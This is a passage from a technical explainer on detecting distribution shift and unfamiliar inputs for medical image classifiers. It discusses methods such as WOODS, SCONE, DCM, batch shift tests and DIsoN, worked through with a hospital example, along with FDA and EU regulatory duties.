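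Methods with statistical guarantees still need local data. Conformal prediction, for example, needs a small calibration set from the new distribution. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, point out that such a set is often unavailable when a system first goes into use.

The number of labelled photographs also matters. If doctors check 200 randomly chosen photographs that passed and the true error rate is 16.7%, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The hospital couldn't tell this result apart from the 20% it would have without the signal. With 1,000 photographs, the margin shrinks to about 2.3 points.

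These checks have to continue after the trial. Doctors who review only flagged photographs never see the 300 unflagged errors, and they may come to trust the signal because half its alarms are right. Reviewing a random sample of 50 unflagged photographs each week would reveal about eight errors and, over a few months, show whether the error rate is rising. It would not catch a sudden failure within days, and it would provide little information about rare diseases, which may not appear in the sample.

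### Training on unlabelled images from the new site

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced WOODS, the method from the apple-leaf study that trains on a collection of unlabelled images from everyday use. It assumes that the collection is a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the unknown share of foreign images. WOODS starts with an ordinary trained classifier and trains it further to reject as much of the collection as possible, subject to two limits. The network may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled training images, and its classification error must stay below $\tau$.

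Suppose 200 of 2,000 collected images are foreign and $\alpha$ is 5%. The network can reject only about 90 of the 1,800 familiar images. To reject more images, it has to find the foreign ones without labels. WOODS uses the energy score to decide what to reject and enforces the limits with penalties that grow when the network exceeds them.

On CIFAR-100, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, WOODS missed 48.1 percentage points fewer foreign images than a strong method trained only on familiar data, and 7.4 points fewer than outlier exposure. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), a later theoretical paper that follows the same experimental setup, describes mixing one foreign dataset into the collection, by default as 10% of the images, and testing on that same dataset. This setup is favourable because a network trained on a collection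 containing house numbers is tested on other house numbers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also examined cases where the later foreign images differ from those in the collection.

The share of foreign images, $\pi$, matters too. Part of the error term in the team's theoretical guarantee is proportional to $1/\pi$, so that part is ten times larger with 1% foreign images than with 10%. A hospital would normally receive a far smaller share of foreign images than the 50% that Shah used.

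#### Why WOODS could reject every photograph from a new camera

WOODS assumes that the familiar images in the collection come from the same source as the labelled ones. This holds if hospital A retrains its own classifier. At hospital B, however, every photograph comes from the new camera, while the labelled photographs that set the two limits come from hospital A. If the network can tell the cameras apart, it can reject all 2,000 of hospital B's photographs based on the camera alone without exceeding either limit, and every patient would be sent to a doctor.

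Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. They trained WOODS on handwritten digits with a collection of 30% familiar digits, 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. WOODS missed only 0.2% of the clothing, but it classified 97.9% of ordinary digits correctly and only 88.1% of corrupted ones. Bai and colleagues explain that WOODS puts the rejection boundary as close to the familiar images as it can. The corrupted digits end up on the wrong side, where training lowers all their logits and makes the classes harder to tell apart.

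The proposed alternative, SCONE, requires most familiar images to have an energy below a negative margin $\eta$, instead of just below zero. This also lowers the energy of similar images, including photographs of known classes under changed conditions. Accuracy on corrupted digits rose to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed almost the same. On CIFAR-10 images under changed conditions, SCONE's accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 52.8% for WOODS. These figures do not compare either method with ordinary training.

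The theory behind SCONE shows what it needs in order to work. Bai and colleagues assume that every changed image lies within a distance $\delta$, in feature space, of a familiar image with the same label. They also assume that the difference between two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the two logits are equal and opposite and every familiar image meets the margin, a changed image keeps the correct label as long as

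$$\eta \le -\ln\left(e^{L\delta/2}+e^{-L\delta/2}\right).$$

The margin has to be about −2.0 or lower when $L\delta = 4$ and about −4.0 or lower when $L\delta = 8$, so images that have moved further need a wider margin.

Hospital B can't measure $\delta$ without labels. The assumption also fails in the most dangerous case, where the new camera's colours make a diseased retina look like hospital A's healthy ones. The nearest familiar photograph then has the wrong label, and SCONE would tend to make the network more confident in its mistake. SCONE therefore suits developers who want the network to keep working under mild changes, but it can't replace a signal that flags likely errors.

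#### Lowering confidence on the new images

Choi, Tajwar and Lee (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, build on outlier exposure but choose the second dataset differently. Their method, data-driven confidence minimisation (DCM), lowers the network's confidence on an "uncertainty dataset". The main condition in their analysis is that this dataset contains unknown examples similar to those the network will receive later. They prove that the network can then detect such examples, even if familiar images are left in the dataset.

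The formula for the ideal output under outlier exposure helps explain why familiar images in the unlabelled collection do little harm. If the penalty weight is 0.5 and the collection is 90% familiar, a familiar image has a weight as a task image of $1/(1+0.5\times 0.9)$, or about 0.69, because it appears both among the labelled images and in the collection. With two classes and a certain label, its ideal confidence is about 84%. A foreign image appears only in the collection, so its ideal confidence is 50%. Familiar images still rank above foreign ones, but the network is poorly calibrated because its confidence is only 84% on answers that are always right.

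This reasoning again requires labelled images that look like the familiar part of the collection. If hospital B supplies only unlabelled photographs, training can push the predictions for all of them towards 50%. One way to avoid this is to label some of them, then put the ones the model reads correctly in the task data and the ones it misreads in the uncertainty dataset. That would suit an alarm for likely errors, and DCM's developers apply their method to selective classification, in which a model abstains from doubtful answers. But it takes as much expert time as labelling photographs to improve the diagnosis, which might be a better use of the labelled photographs.

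All three methods need images from the new site before they can help, so they offer no protection in the first weeks. Retraining also changes the network, so the team has to repeat the held-out tests and choose a new threshold.

### Testing a week's images together

Staff can detect some changes without machine learning. Anthony and colleagues point out that the metadata stored with a medical image can identify a new device or site. A simple program can compare the scanner model in each file with a list of the models in the training data. This check won't detect a smudged lens or a bad batch of stain, so hospitals also need a test that uses the images.

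A group of images can reveal a change that is almost invisible in any one of them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways to detect such changes. These methods generally reduce each image to a few numbers, such as the class probabilities from a trained classifier, and then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of those numbers in new images with their distribution in a reference set. Reducing the images with a trained classifier worked best in this comparison.

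The AUROC for separating new images from reference images can serve as the basis of such a test, because it should be close to 50% if nothing has changed. For $n$ new images and $m$ reference images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}.$$

The next table applies this to the AUROCs that Gutbrod and colleagues measured with ordinary medical classifiers. It gives the expected distance from 50%, in standard errors, assuming 10,000 reference images. A distance above 3 is strong evidence of a change.

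| Change and score | AUROC | 20 images | 200 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from a new scanner, softmax confidence | 53.4% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Slides from a new scanner, nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| Surgical smoke, softmax confidence | 32.0% | 2.8 | 8.7 | 25.5 |

Softmax confidence is nearly useless for recognising a single slide image from the new scanner, but a batch of 2,000 images would reveal the change. The classifier was more confident on smoky frames than on clear ones, so a threshold on single images fails badly there. A batch test can still use the score because it checks for a difference in either direction. With a limit of three standard errors and one test a week, a hospital where nothing changed would get a false alarm about once every seven years.

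The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but crops from the same slide or frames from the same operation are not. Two thousand crops from 20 slides may carry little more information about the scanner than 20 independent images. Staff should therefore group the images by patient or slide before testing.

A batch alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. The scores may shift because a screening campaign has brought in more healthy people, even though the network is as accurate on their photographs as before. The test also has limited sensitivity, since one misfiled X-ray among 2,000 photographs has almost no effect on it. It can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same, however many images arrive.

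At hospital B, the test would probably raise an alarm every week, because the camera differs from hospital A's. Once doctors have checked the network's accuracy there, the hospital can use its own checked photographs as the reference set. Later alarms would point to a further change, such as a software update or a fault in the lens.

To find out what has changed, staff can train a second classifier to tell the new images from the reference images. If it succeeds on held-out examples, the two groups differ, and the images it scores as most likely to be new are good ones for a doctor to inspect. Rabanser and colleagues found that such classifiers helped describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful. A doctor still has to diagnose some of the new images to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

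### Comparing one image with the original training data

A direct comparison usually requires both sets of images to be in one place. The manufacturer often can't send its training data to every hospital, and hospitals may not be allowed to send out their patients' images. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves both sets where they are.

For each new image, Decentralized Isolation Networks (DIsoN) train a small classifier to separate that image from the training data. This should take fewer training rounds if the image has an unfamiliar feature than if it resembles the training data. The number of rounds is the score, and a low score means the image is probably unlike the training data.

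In each round, the hospital trains a copy of the network to label its one image as "new", and the manufacturer trains another copy to label the training images as "old". They exchange only the network's weights and average them, with the manufacturer's copy counting for 80% of the average. If each side takes a single training step per round, the result is the same as training on all the images in one place. With 16 training images in a batch, the 80% share is equivalent to including the new image four times. In practice each side takes more steps per round, which reduces communication but makes the result only approximately the same.

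Training stops when the network has recognised the new image at five checks in a row and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly. Small random changes to the images, such as rotations, keep the network from memorising the new image. On skin photographs, these changes raised the AUROC by almost 14 points.

The best version compares the new image only with training images of the class that the main classifier predicts for it. Wagner and colleagues tested it against seven other methods, none of which was outlier exposure. Of those seven, CIDER was the best on average for the first three tasks below, and PALM was the best for the moderately different tissue images and for images from other applications.

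| Task | DIsoN, AUROC | Best competing average or result, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers on chest X-rays | 83.9 | 77.7 |
| Rulers on skin photographs | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| Text on breast ultrasound images | 66.6 | 61.0 |
| Moderately different tissue images, average of seven groups | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Tissue images from other medical applications | 98.3 | 99.4 |

The fourth row is the closest to hospital B's problem, and its result of 69% is modest. The seven groups differ from the training data in cancer type as well as in staining and scanners, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of new equipment. Like most detection studies, this one tested whether foreign images could be detected, not whether the main classifier misread them.

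DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image, so processing the 2,000 photographs in hospital B's week one at a time would take between 22 and 133 hours. A hospital could save time by using DIsoN only on a random sample, or only on photographs that a faster score flags as doubtful, though the second option would miss unfamiliar photographs that the faster score fails to flag.

To protect privacy, the hospital should also check how much of a patient's image someone could reconstruct from the weights it sends before relying on the method. It never sends the image itself, but it has just trained those weights on a single patient's image.

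### What regulators require and advise

Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU guidance highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle unfamiliar inputs. They cite, among other documents, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer tells the FDA in advance which changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. They could include retraining on images from new hospitals. In separate draft guidance from January 2025, which is not legally binding, the FDA encourages manufacturers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release.

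EU law goes further on monitoring in general. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. It also requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions.

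None of these texts sets a minimum share of errors that an uncertainty signal must catch, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to agree on one. Hospital B also risks taking on the legal obligations of a manufacturer if it retrains the network on its own, because the Medical Device Regulation can impose them on anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.
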